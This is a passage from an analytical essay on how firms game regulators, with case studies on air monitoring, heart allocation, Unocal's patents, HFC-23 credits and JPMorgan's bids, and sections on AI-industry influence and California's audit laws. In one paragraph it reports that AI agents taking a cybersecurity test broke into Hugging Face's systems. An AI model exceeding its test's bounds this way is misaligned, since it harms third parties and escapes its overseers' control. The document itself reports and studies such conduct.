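The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined later years using a different measure of pollution.

| Monitor schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
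| Every day | No difference | About 4% worse when off |
| One day in three | Less than 0.3%, not significant | About 9% worse when off |
| One day in six | 1.6% worse when off | Inconclusive |

The Inspector General's results and Zou's disagree for daily monitors and for those that run one day in three. The Inspector General's 4% for daily monitors can't come from the published schedule, because those monitors are supposed to run all the time. Agencies might switch them off when they expect bad air. The Inspector General's measure also combines satellite data with readings from the monitors, so its accuracy may change when a monitor is off. Zou's measure does not depend on the monitors, so it is the better test of the schedule's effect.

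The Inspector General also checked sites one by one. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days at 151 of the 423 sites with intermittent schedules, far more than chance would produce, but at only 22 of the 609 daily sites. At 31 of these 173 sites, correcting for the difference would have raised the reading from below the limit to above it. The analysis did not show deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site.

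Local governments could hide pollution more directly by switching off a monitor when pollution is high. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test for whether they do this. A preliminary 2022 EPA analysis, described by the Inspector General, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days, but it found no such tendency in the network as a whole.

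The schedule matters less than it did, because the share of fine-particle monitors that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. The EPA accepted both of the Inspector General's recommendations. By September 2025 it had limited calendar access to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, but it had not yet begun the regular screening of sites against other measures of pollution.

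The restriction should make gaming harder for factories. But local agencies still have the calendar, and Zou's evidence on warnings points to local government. Regular screening would help with both factories and agencies, since it compares monitored with unmonitored days regardless of who causes the difference.

### Moving up the list for a heart

Donor hearts are scarce, so the network that runs organ transplants in the United States ranks patients by urgency. Until October 2018 it used three levels, and most patients were in the top one. It then switched to six levels to distinguish the most urgent patients from the rest and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

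The new ranking depends partly on how doctors are treating the patient. As *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains, patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart move blood, rose in the ranking, while stable patients with an implanted pump, who can live at home, fell.

Doctors choose the device. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency patients in the four years before the change with those in the four years from January 2019. It leaves out patients on machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs.

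| High-urgency patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
| Died while waiting | 19% | 7% |
| Alive three years after a transplant | 86% | 85% |

*Bridging Over Troubled Waters* notes that balloon pumps are easy to use and that some patients can walk around with one while they wait. Doctors may therefore have had good medical reasons to use more of them, but the pumps had the same advantages before 2018. Patients with certain rarer heart conditions provide stronger evidence of gaming, because devices of this kind do not generally help them. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* finds that most of these patients joined the list at the fourth level but tended to be at the second by their transplant, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps.

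A doctor can also ask for an exception by arguing that a patient is as ill as others at a higher level. The network expected the additional levels to reduce the need for exceptions. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that exceptions instead rose to between 30% and 40% of listings. Regional review boards approve more than 95% of requests, and most of the rest succeed on appeal.

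*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* provides evidence that many exceptions correct errors in the criteria. Patients with exceptions are less likely to die while waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria, which suggests that doctors ask for too many. However, those at the two most urgent levels died much more often than patients at the levels below, so moving them down would not have been more accurate, even though they died less often than others at their own level. At the third and fourth levels, patients with exceptions died more often than others at the same level.

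Shorter waits must explain part of the fall in deaths from 19% to 7%, since patients had less time in which to die. But if doctors moved less sick patients into the high-urgency group, its death rate would have fallen even if nobody's chances had improved. Suppose 19 of 100 urgent patients die. If another 100 patients join the group and 2 of them die, the rate drops to 10.5%. The comparison also leaves out patients at the lower levels, who may wait longer when others move ahead of them.

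Doctors can do this with good motives. A doctor who believes her patient needs a heart soon has a duty to that patient, and if other hospitals use balloon pumps and exceptions, holding back puts her patient at a disadvantage. Every form she files may be accurate. But if all doctors use these methods, a high priority level becomes a less reliable sign of who is sickest, and patients may undergo a procedure they would not otherwise have needed.

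### Foresight and the alternatives

The European car test looks the most like a design error. Ratings were already 12% to 20% too low before the limit existed, and manufacturers paid the laboratories. American law was much more explicit about which cars manufacturers could submit and how laboratories should test them, so the EU had a better example to follow. It could also have set a stricter limit to allow for some gaming. Even so, the rule may have been better than nothing, because new models used about 9% less fuel on the road in 2014 than in 2008. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the rule, and Reynaert and Sallee do not estimate whether the rest was worth its cost.

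The bank supervisors foresaw the danger, since they insisted on approving each model and sometimes waited years for more data. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, too many to check. Behn and colleagues found that interest rates predicted defaults better than the banks' official estimates did, so a supervisor could use the rates to spot suspicious estimates. But if it based capital requirements on them, then by Goodhart's law, banks would probably start to distort the rates too.

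Even with the understated risks, the new rule made banks hold about €46 billion against the loans in question, so it was far better than no requirement. The realistic alternative, though, was the old flat requirement. Whether the new rule was better than that depends on how much the public gained from cheaper credit for safe borrowers, which nobody in this debate has measured well.

The EPA probably saw that a public calendar could be gamed. But the calendar let technicians plan their visits, and industry representatives told the agency that rearranging production around it would not be profitable. According to Zou, running a monitor one day in six cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for every day, and saved about $12 million nationwide. That saving might justify an average error of 1.6%, but it does not justify an error of 7% in a county close to the limit, and the EPA could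 have required daily monitoring in those counties first. Even a gamed monitor was better than none, since pollution rose on the former monitoring days after a monitor closed.

Some rule for allocating donor hearts was unavoidable, because somebody has to decide who gets each one. The network should have expected doctors to change treatments that affected a patient's rank, and some people raised concerns about how heavily the criteria relied on treatments. It did guard against this by requiring objective evidence, for most patients at the top levels, that the heart wasn't supplying the body with enough blood. Exceptions let doctors get around that safeguard, but a rule without them would fail patients whose danger the standard tests miss. The new system probably works better than the old one, which put most patients in its top level, though the evidence would be stronger if the studies had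 followed everyone on the list.

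## Three documented cases in gasoline, carbon credits and electricity

Unlike field data, agency orders and court papers sometimes show both what a firm intended and what the regulator knew when it wrote the rule. This makes it possible to judge whether the regulator made a good choice that the firm still exploited, or designed the rule badly. Almost every loophole looks obvious in hindsight, so calling a rule badly designed requires evidence that the regulator could have adopted a better one without undue burden.

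### Unocal's patents on cleaner gasoline

In 1988 California's legislature ordered the state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), to cut vehicle emissions of smog-forming organic gases by at least 55% and nitrogen oxides by at least 15% by the end of 2000. It told CARB to use cost-effective measures. One such measure was to change what went into gasoline.

CARB adopted its new gasoline standard in November 1991. The standard limited eight properties of the fuel, including its benzene and sulphur content and its T50, the temperature at which half of it has evaporated. From 1994 refiners could also sell other blends if a mathematical model predicted that the emissions would be no worse.

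The oil company Unocal supplied some of the research. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, accused it of deceiving CARB in the process. The FTC's *Complaint* (2003) gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Unocal | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | Applies for a patent on low-emission gasoline | |
| Early June 1991 | | Discusses draft limits that leave out T50 |
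| Late June 1991 | Shows CARB its research on T50 but doesn't mention the application | |
| August 1991 | Tells CARB that its data are "non-proprietary" | |
| October 1991 | | Publishes Unocal's equations |
| November 1991 | | Adopts the standard, with a limit on T50 |
| March 1992 | Amends its patent claims to fit the standard more closely | |
| February 1994 | Receives the patent | |
| January 1995 | Announces the patent | |

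Unocal's pending claims covered five of the eight properties in the standard. By the time Unocal announced the patent, refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants. Six large oil companies sued to invalidate the patent and lost. A jury ordered them to pay 5.75 cents for every gallon that infringed it, and they paid Unocal $91 million in damages, costs and legal fees for the first five months of sales. Unocal later obtained four more patents from the same research.

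The FTC estimated that a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon on all of California's summer gasoline would cost refiners more than $500 million a year. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every gallon infringed and every refiner paid the full rate. On those assumptions the total would be about $570 million, since Californians used about 14.8 billion gallons a year and the summer standard applied for up to eight months. Unocal offered other refiners licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon, and the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Unocal expected to earn $75 million to $150 million a year. Unocal's own economist had testified that refiners would pass on 90% of any royalty to drivers.

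The royalty Unocal can charge depends on when it announces its patent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refiners can meet CARB's target with blend A for 10 cents a gallon or with blend B for 12, and that Unocal has a patent on A. If everybody knows this before the refiners build anything, Unocal can charge at most 2 cents, because at any higher royalty B is cheaper. Now suppose the refiners have already converted their plants to make A, and that the conversion accounted for 7 of the 10 cents. Continuing with A costs them only another 3 cents a gallon, while switching to B still costs 12, so Unocal can charge up to 9 cents. By staying silent until the refiners have converted their plants, Unocal gains up to 7 cents a gallon, even if A was the right choice all along.

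#### From the patent office to the settlement

Unocal itself revealed the patent in a press release. The accusation of deceit took much longer to reach a hearing. According to Unocal, the refiners raised it in their lawsuit but dropped it in 1997. In July 2001 CARB's executive officer, Michael Kenny, wrote to the FTC, urging it to act.

The case then depended on whether a company may mislead a regulator without breaking competition law. American courts protect lobbying from competition-law claims, even when the lobbyist wants a rule that will hurt its competitors. In November 2003, an administrative judge dismissed the complaint because he considered Unocal's conduct protected lobbying (FTC, 2003). The FTC's commissioners overruled him in July 2004. In *Opinion of the Commission*, their chairman, Muris, rejected the claim that the protection covers deliberate misrepresentations made to win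 a monopoly. At that stage the commissioners had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so they decided only the legal question, not what had happened.

Unocal settled in June 2005, while Chevron was buying Unocal's parent company. The settlement came after the hearing but before the judge had ruled, so nobody ever decided what had happened. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2005) sets out the terms. Unocal would stop enforcing the patents, give up their remaining term to the public and drop its lawsuits. It did not admit to breaking the law or to the facts the FTC alleged. Chevron had little reason to object, since it was one of the refiners that owed royalties.

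The settlement gave the FTC everything it had asked for on the patents. But it bound only Unocal and its new owner, so it did not require other companies to disclose patents in later rulemakings.

#### Unocal's defence

Unocal argued that the FTC had misread the word "non-proprietary". In its *Answer of Respondent Union Oil Company of California* (2003), it said that CARB had asked it to lift the confidentiality of its data so that CARB could add them to a larger database, and that it had used the word to mean only that the data were no longer secret. It also said that it had never charged anyone for using the data and that CARB had never asked about patents.

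According to *FTC* (2003), in the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, Unocal's chief lawyer said that Chevron and another oil company, ARCO, had also given CARB information without telling it about their pending patent applications for cleaner gasoline.

Unocal's *Respondent's Post-Trial Brief* (2005) cites testimony from the CARB official in charge of the rulemaking that, when he received the August letter, it did not occur to him that it had anything to do with patents. Unocal also argued that CARB had copied its standard from a gasoline that ARCO had developed. ARCO's president had called the two "almost identical", and an ARCO representative had attended dozens of meetings with CARB. Unocal had opposed fixed limits on the contents of gasoline and wanted CARB to regulate emissions instead.

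This account comes from a party to the case, and the official's testimony helps Unocal less than it seems to. If he never thought about patents, the letter's wording did not mislead him, but he also set the standard without knowing that one company might charge for its use. CARB later sided with the FTC, joining California and other states in the *Brief of the States of California* (2004), which supported the complaint.

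#### Was CARB outplayed?

The FTC alleged that Unocal's staff had discussed how to get regulators to use its research so that the company could earn royalties. If so, Unocal manipulated CARB by selecting evidence to steer its choice. It is unclear from the public record whether Unocal also changed that choice. A CARB employee testified that with full knowledge the agency would have adopted the federal gasoline rules instead. But the FTC's economist had not compared the alternatives and could not rule out that CARB's standard would still have been the best one. Unocal's expert testified that the federal rules would have left Californians far worse off.

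There is a stronger case that refiners lost money because they learned about the patent too late. Even if CARB would have chosen the same standard, refiners who knew about the patent before they were committed could have bargained over the royalty or designed their plants to avoid it. Unocal's economist disputed this too, testifying that the refiners would have made the same decisions.

CARB could have protected itself with very little effort by asking every company that submitted research to disclose its patents and applications. The big American carmakers and 14 oil companies, including Unocal, had already taken a similar precaution. Their October 1989 agreement on joint fuel research barred members from seeking patents on the joint work except to keep the results free for everyone. CARB also had a cost study from an oil industry association that included royalties on other companies' patents,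 so it knew that royalties could affect the cost of a standard. Unocal might have lied in reply, but the lie would have been much easier to prove than the meaning of "non-proprietary".

CARB therefore made an avoidable error by not asking, though it may have chosen well among the standards. Puller treats the case as an example of raising rivals' costs, which fits the years when Unocal was still a refiner. After Unocal sold its refineries in 1997, it no longer competed to sell gasoline and profited from the royalties alone.

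### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Unocal hid a cost from its regulator. The makers of a common refrigerant, by contrast, were paid under a public rule that made their waste worth more than their product.

The refrigerant, HCFC-22, is also a raw material for non-stick coatings. Factories that make it produce a small amount of another gas, HFC-23, as waste. Under the accounting rules of the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. No general rule required factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, and many vented it.

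The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, aimed to cut emissions wherever it was cheapest to do so. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. Governments and companies in richer countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own emissions limits. The mechanism's Executive Board decided how to calculate the number of credits, but the market set their price.

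Suppose a credit sells for €10 and a tonne of HCFC-22 for €2,000. The number of credits depends on how much HFC-23 the factory makes along with each tonne of HCFC-22.

| HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22 | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value of credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | €1,170 |
| 1.5% | about 176 | €1,755 |
| 3% | 351 | €3,510 |

At 3%, the waste earns producers far more than the refrigerant does. In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), Michael Wara estimated that the HFC-23 projects would generate credits worth about €4.7 billion by 2012, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He found that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

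Without limits, it would have paid to build a factory, burn the HFC-23 and throw the refrigerant away. The Board foresaw this, so it excluded new factories and capped the production that could earn credits at each factory's peak in the early 2000s. It also capped creditable waste, as a share of production, at the lowest level the factory had recorded in those years, and never allowed more than 3%. Because the caps were based on past years, a factory could not raise them by producing more waste later.

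But a factory still had a financial incentive to stay at its cap. Cutting its waste from 3% to 1.5% would lose it €1,755 for every tonne of refrigerant it made. Lambert Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism* that some factories produced more HFC-23 when they could claim credits for it than when they could not.

The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where factories earned credits under a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, studied every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. All of them increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels when they could earn more credits by doing so. There were only a few projects, and factories can have technical reasons for producing more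 waste, but those reasons are unlikely to have arisen at all of them just as the extra waste became valuable.

The harm depends on what the factory would otherwise have done. Suppose it would have had a waste rate of 1.5% and vented the waste, emitting 175.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for each tonne of refrigerant. If it keeps the same rate, destroys the waste and sells the credits, the buyers may emit 175.5 tonnes more, and total emissions are unchanged. If it raises the rate to 3%, destroys all the waste and sells the credits, the buyers may emit 351 tonnes more, so total emissions can be 175.5 tonnes higher than with no scheme.

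Campaigners and researchers exposed the problem by comparing a factory's waste in different periods, using the monitoring reports that project operators had to publish. In 2010 the group CDM Watch asked the Board to revise its method. The Board held up new credits while it investigated, and in 2011 it cut the creditable share of waste to 1%. In June 2011 the European Union, the largest market for the credits, banned the use of HFC-23 credits in its emissions trading system from 2013, with a few months' grace for credits earned earlier.

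The Board deserves some credit for predicting and preventing the worst abuse, but it could have avoided its remaining error. Even if it did not know how little waste each factory could achieve, it could have set the lower limit at the start with little risk that any factory would vent its waste gas instead of destroying it. By Wara's figures, destroying the gas cost roughly 2% of what the credits were worth, or about €75 per tonne of refrigerant at a 3% waste rate. Credits for a 1% rate would still have brought in €1,170 per tonne.

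The governments that designed the mechanism made the larger choice, which was to pay the market price for every tonne, however little it cost to prevent. Wara proposed that rich countries instead pay factories only the cost of destroying the gas, which would have removed nearly all the profit from making more of it.

HFC-23 pollution continued after the payments ended. Under a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020, and China and India reported large cuts before then. Yet Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions*, measured the gas in the atmosphere and found that emissions in 2018 were the highest on record. Overpaying factories to destroy the gas was wasteful, but factories that are neither paid nor forced to destroy it may go back to venting it.

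### JPMorgan's electricity bids

The operator of an electricity market chooses, usually a day ahead, which power plants will run, aiming to get enough power at the lowest cost. Many plants cannot start instantly or run below a certain output, so a plant that the operator switches on may earn less from its sales than it spends. If plant owners had to bear that risk, they would raise their bids or stay out of the market. Operators therefore pay them the difference, called a make-whole payment.

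California's grid operator could not know each plant's exact costs. It let owners declare costs for running at minimum output that were up to twice the operator's own estimate.

When JPMorgan bought another bank, Bear Stearns, in 2008, it acquired control of the output of several old gas-fired power plants in California. The plants were usually too expensive to run at market prices. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale electricity markets, JPMorgan's energy-trading subsidiary used 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012 to obtain make-whole payments.

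A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a bid could work. A plant must produce at least 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in any hour it runs, at a cost of $50 per MWh. The market price is $35 per MWh, so an honest bid would fail. The trader declares a minimum running cost of $10,000 an hour, twice the true figure. She also offers 200 MWh above the minimum at minus $30 per MWh, meaning she would pay the market to take them.

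The operator's software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand. It adds the $10,000 to minus $6,000 for the extra power and sees 300 MWh for $4,000. The same power would cost $10,500 elsewhere, so it switches the plant on. On the day, the trader buys back the extra 200 MWh at the same $35 she sold them for and never produces them. Suppose the payment formula ignores power that the plant did not produce. The minus $6,000 then disappears from the calculation, and this remains:

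| Item | Amount per hour |
|---|---|
| Sales of 100 MWh at $35 | $3,500 |
| Make-whole payment, up to the declared cost of $10,000 | $6,500 |
| True running cost | −$5,000 |
| Profit | $5,000 |

Electricity customers pay $10,000 for power that was available for $3,500. The offer that made the plant look cheap has cost the trader nothing.

Specialists who monitor the markets for the operators noticed the bids and alerted FERC. California's operator changed its payment rules in 2011, and JPMorgan's traders switched to other strategies. In November 2012 FERC suspended the subsidiary's right to sell power at market prices for six months, because the subsidiary had given the operator and FERC misleading information during the inquiry.

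In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits, $124 million of it to California and $1 million to the Midwest. The subsidiary admitted the facts set out in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. The bank had maintained earlier that its bids were lawful. As with Unocal, the settlement meant that no court tested the argument.

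The operator was right to make such payments, since without them it would have risked shortages or higher bids. It also had a reason to allow some margin above its own cost estimates, because an honest plant owner with unusually high costs would otherwise lose money each time the plant ran. But a margin of 100% was generous, and it was a mistake to use a formula that ignored part of the winning bid. The operator could have found the mistake by working through a few extreme bids, as the students in the Medicare experiment did without being asked.

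The later strategies are harder to blame on carelessness, because the operator had closed one route and a well-paid team of traders searched the remaining rules for others. An auction with thousands of pages of rules and software will always have some combination that its designers didn't consider, so on these bids the operator was closer to being outwitted.

FERC was better protected than the operator because it enforced a general ban on market manipulation as well as detailed rules, so it could act against a strategy that nobody had thought to prohibit. But honest traders cannot always tell which clever bids a general ban covers. Regulators can also enforce it only after the event, and only if somebody is watching the bids.

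### Why these cases are on record

Each of these cases was documented because somebody had both the evidence and a reason to complain. Refiners faced a royalty on every gallon, the carbon scheme published its factories' figures, and the electricity operators employed people to look for suspicious bids. A firm that manipulates a regulator more quietly, at the expense of customers who each lose a few cents, may never appear in a court file. A regulator that foresees a trick and blocks it doesn't appear in one either, because the manipulation never takes place.

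The cases therefore show how manipulation can work but not how common it is. Suppose three of 1,000 rules are known to have been manipulated. The true number could be three, if every case comes to light, or 300, if one in a hundred does. To settle the question, a researcher would need to examine every rule on a list chosen without regard to how the rules turned out, rather than collect more scandals.

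Luck can play a large part in what happens after a company withholds information from a regulator. If Unocal's lawyer was right, Chevron and ARCO, like Unocal, didn't disclose their own patent applications during the rulemaking for California's gasoline standard. Neither Chevron nor ARCO obtained a patent, so neither could collect royalties, and the FTC brought a case only against Unocal.

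## What has been observed in AI regulation

The public record on AI regulation consists mostly of interviews, public comments, news reports, new laws and test results, and contains nothing like the Unocal file. These sources show clearly that regulators depend on AI companies for information, but they rarely show that a company used this dependence to change a rule.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a risk for well-meaning lawmakers. They know that they don't understand the technology, so they rely on expertise from large technology companies, which have a stake in the answers they give. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also stresses that capture need not involve corruption. Both works explain why manipulation is plausible, but neither documents a case.

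### Who supplies the facts

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
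| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

The fourth item most closely matches the models in which firms control what a regulator knows. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its predecessors, and that companies claimed to know nothing about their data suppliers' labour practices. But a company can have commercial reasons for secrecy, and none of the examples shows that a regulator would have chosen a different rule if it had known more.

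Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that would protect large companies from competition, a concern that came up in only three interviews. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, asked only about harmful influence, and interviewed nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews record what informed outsiders feared in early 2024, before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

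Some of the figures that Wei and colleagues collected are firmer. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with the AI industry. These figures show whom officials heard from, but not whether they heard anything false or one-sided.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing law.

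Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires much more than a matching pattern. A company that says a rule would stifle innovation may be right, and even if it is wrong, it may fail to persuade anyone. The count shows which tactics journalists reported at moments of intense lobbying, but not how often those tactics moved a rule away from the public interest.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 written comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, we would expect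 businesses to have cited the most sources.

Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave the formal evidence to their associations. If so, counting only the companies' own comments would underestimate what industry submits.

Many commenters cited their own organisation's work. Tran and colleagues checked 779 commenters for this and found that 38 of them, including only ten businesses, accounted for 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. But universities' own research made up 40% of the works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. This fits poorly with the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses cite their own research most often.

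Counting citations can show whether companies flooded a regulator with information, but not whether they withheld any. Firms in the models gain by leaving things out, and a company that conceals a weakness in its product may submit the same short comment as one that has nothing to conceal. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its own data, and public comments don't cover private meetings. Their study is therefore good evidence against the theory that AI companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with written information, but it provides little evidence about withholding.

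### Writing the European code

The European Union used a more elaborate process to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Because developers of general-purpose models would have to follow the code, they also had separate workshops with the experts.

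Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access. The access is documented, but the claim that it weakened the code is still an allegation. To test that claim, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts with what developers asked for at each stage, and check whether other participants had asked for the same changes.

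The Commission published the final code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that the code did not give every developer what it wanted, though it may still have suited some of them. Separate workshops also have a legitimate use, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. As in Tai's model of influence, they may share more if they expect this information to affect the result.

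### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator that can't trust a developer's account of itself can ask an independent auditor to check it. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on such audits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

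Her law, AB 1405, covers audits that check whether the controls on an AI system comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry them out. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes its rules on independence:

- Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement.
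- They may not review their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary and more prestigious class of auditor, the independent verification organisation. The state will award this title to auditors that show expertise in assessing the risks of AI.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and a developer that wants one can choose and pay the auditor. The legal text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops a developer from buying a favourable report outright, but the verifier still knows that the developer can hire someone else next year. In the Gujarat audit trial, auditors became honest only after the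 researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them.

SB 813 doesn't assign verifiers to developers, pay them from a common fund, or provide for anyone to repeat a sample of their tests. The state must set up procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest or false statements, but it can use them only after someone discovers the conflict or false statement.

Under the law, each applicant also proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use. This lets a developer choose its test by choosing its verifier. In the earlier example of 100 products, a firm that wants approvals will choose a verifier whose test passes 60 over one whose test passes only the 30 safe ones, even if both verifiers are honest about their results. The state's main protection is to refuse the title to verifiers with weak methods.

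California will need outside help to judge those methods, and SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors can help because they know where a test is weak and will object if it favours a rival, but they have less reason to object to a test that is easy for all of them.

Developers may want an audit because another part of SB 813 makes one performed to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Mondaq expects that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A developer that expects a bad report can choose not to commission one. This matters less if courts, insurers and customers treat a missing audit as a warning, because developers with good systems would then want audits to prove their quality, and developers without audits would stand out.

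Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, but a requirement to be audited doesn't make the auditor strict. If developers hire and replace their own auditors, as companies usually do with financial auditors, lenient firms have an advantage, and the law brings them more customers.

California may go further. On September 18, Newsom issued an order that brought forward some of the deadlines and asked for recommendations by November 16 on several stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside the offices of the leading developers. The verifiers would see much that a company might not send to an outsider, but they would also work alongside the people they assess. A policy analyst had already told Wei and colleagues that industry probably influenced auditors a little through the conferences they all attended. Sharing an office would give industry many more opportunities to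 influence them.

Independent investigation is also expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and relied on a model from the same family as the agents that carried out the attack.

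There is no sign that the credits made METR's report more favorable to OpenAI. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which OpenAI probably didn't welcome. But an investigator that needs $400,000 from the company it is investigating can't easily proceed if the company refuses. This is another reason to fund such work publicly, besides the one in Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture.

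### Why developers support regulation

The AI industry has no single position on regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed California's two AI auditing bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because they would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that top AI executives met President Trump later that month to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

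AI developers may support rules that hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that damaged start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, a 2025 California safety law that Anthropic had supported, largely exempted smaller companies. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

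The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it leaves open whether Anthropic gains an advantage over companies of its own size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend money to catch up. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and Anthropic had published one in 2023, so the law probably cost Anthropic less than it cost a rival without one.

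A company that sincerely feared AI would behave in much the same way. It would adopt precautions and then ask the government to apply them to everyone, so that it did not lose business to less careful rivals. One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought some companies really did want public safety to be a priority. A company can also have both motives, as DuPont may have when it supported limits on CFCs.

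Accusations of regulatory capture can be self-serving, because a company or investor that wants no regulation can describe any proposal as a plot by its competitors. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations. They also report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. A company's private lobbying is therefore better evidence of what it wants than its public statements.

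A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence of its motives when the rule burdens the company. SB 813 imposes no duty on developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by backing it, and their support is weak evidence of their motives. Stronger evidence would be a developer's support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, such as mandatory audits by someone it could not choose. As with Syngenta and its old pesticide, whether the rule is good does not depend on the supporter's motive.

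### Limits based on computing power

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them. Many have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. One advantage of this measure is that developers can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from).

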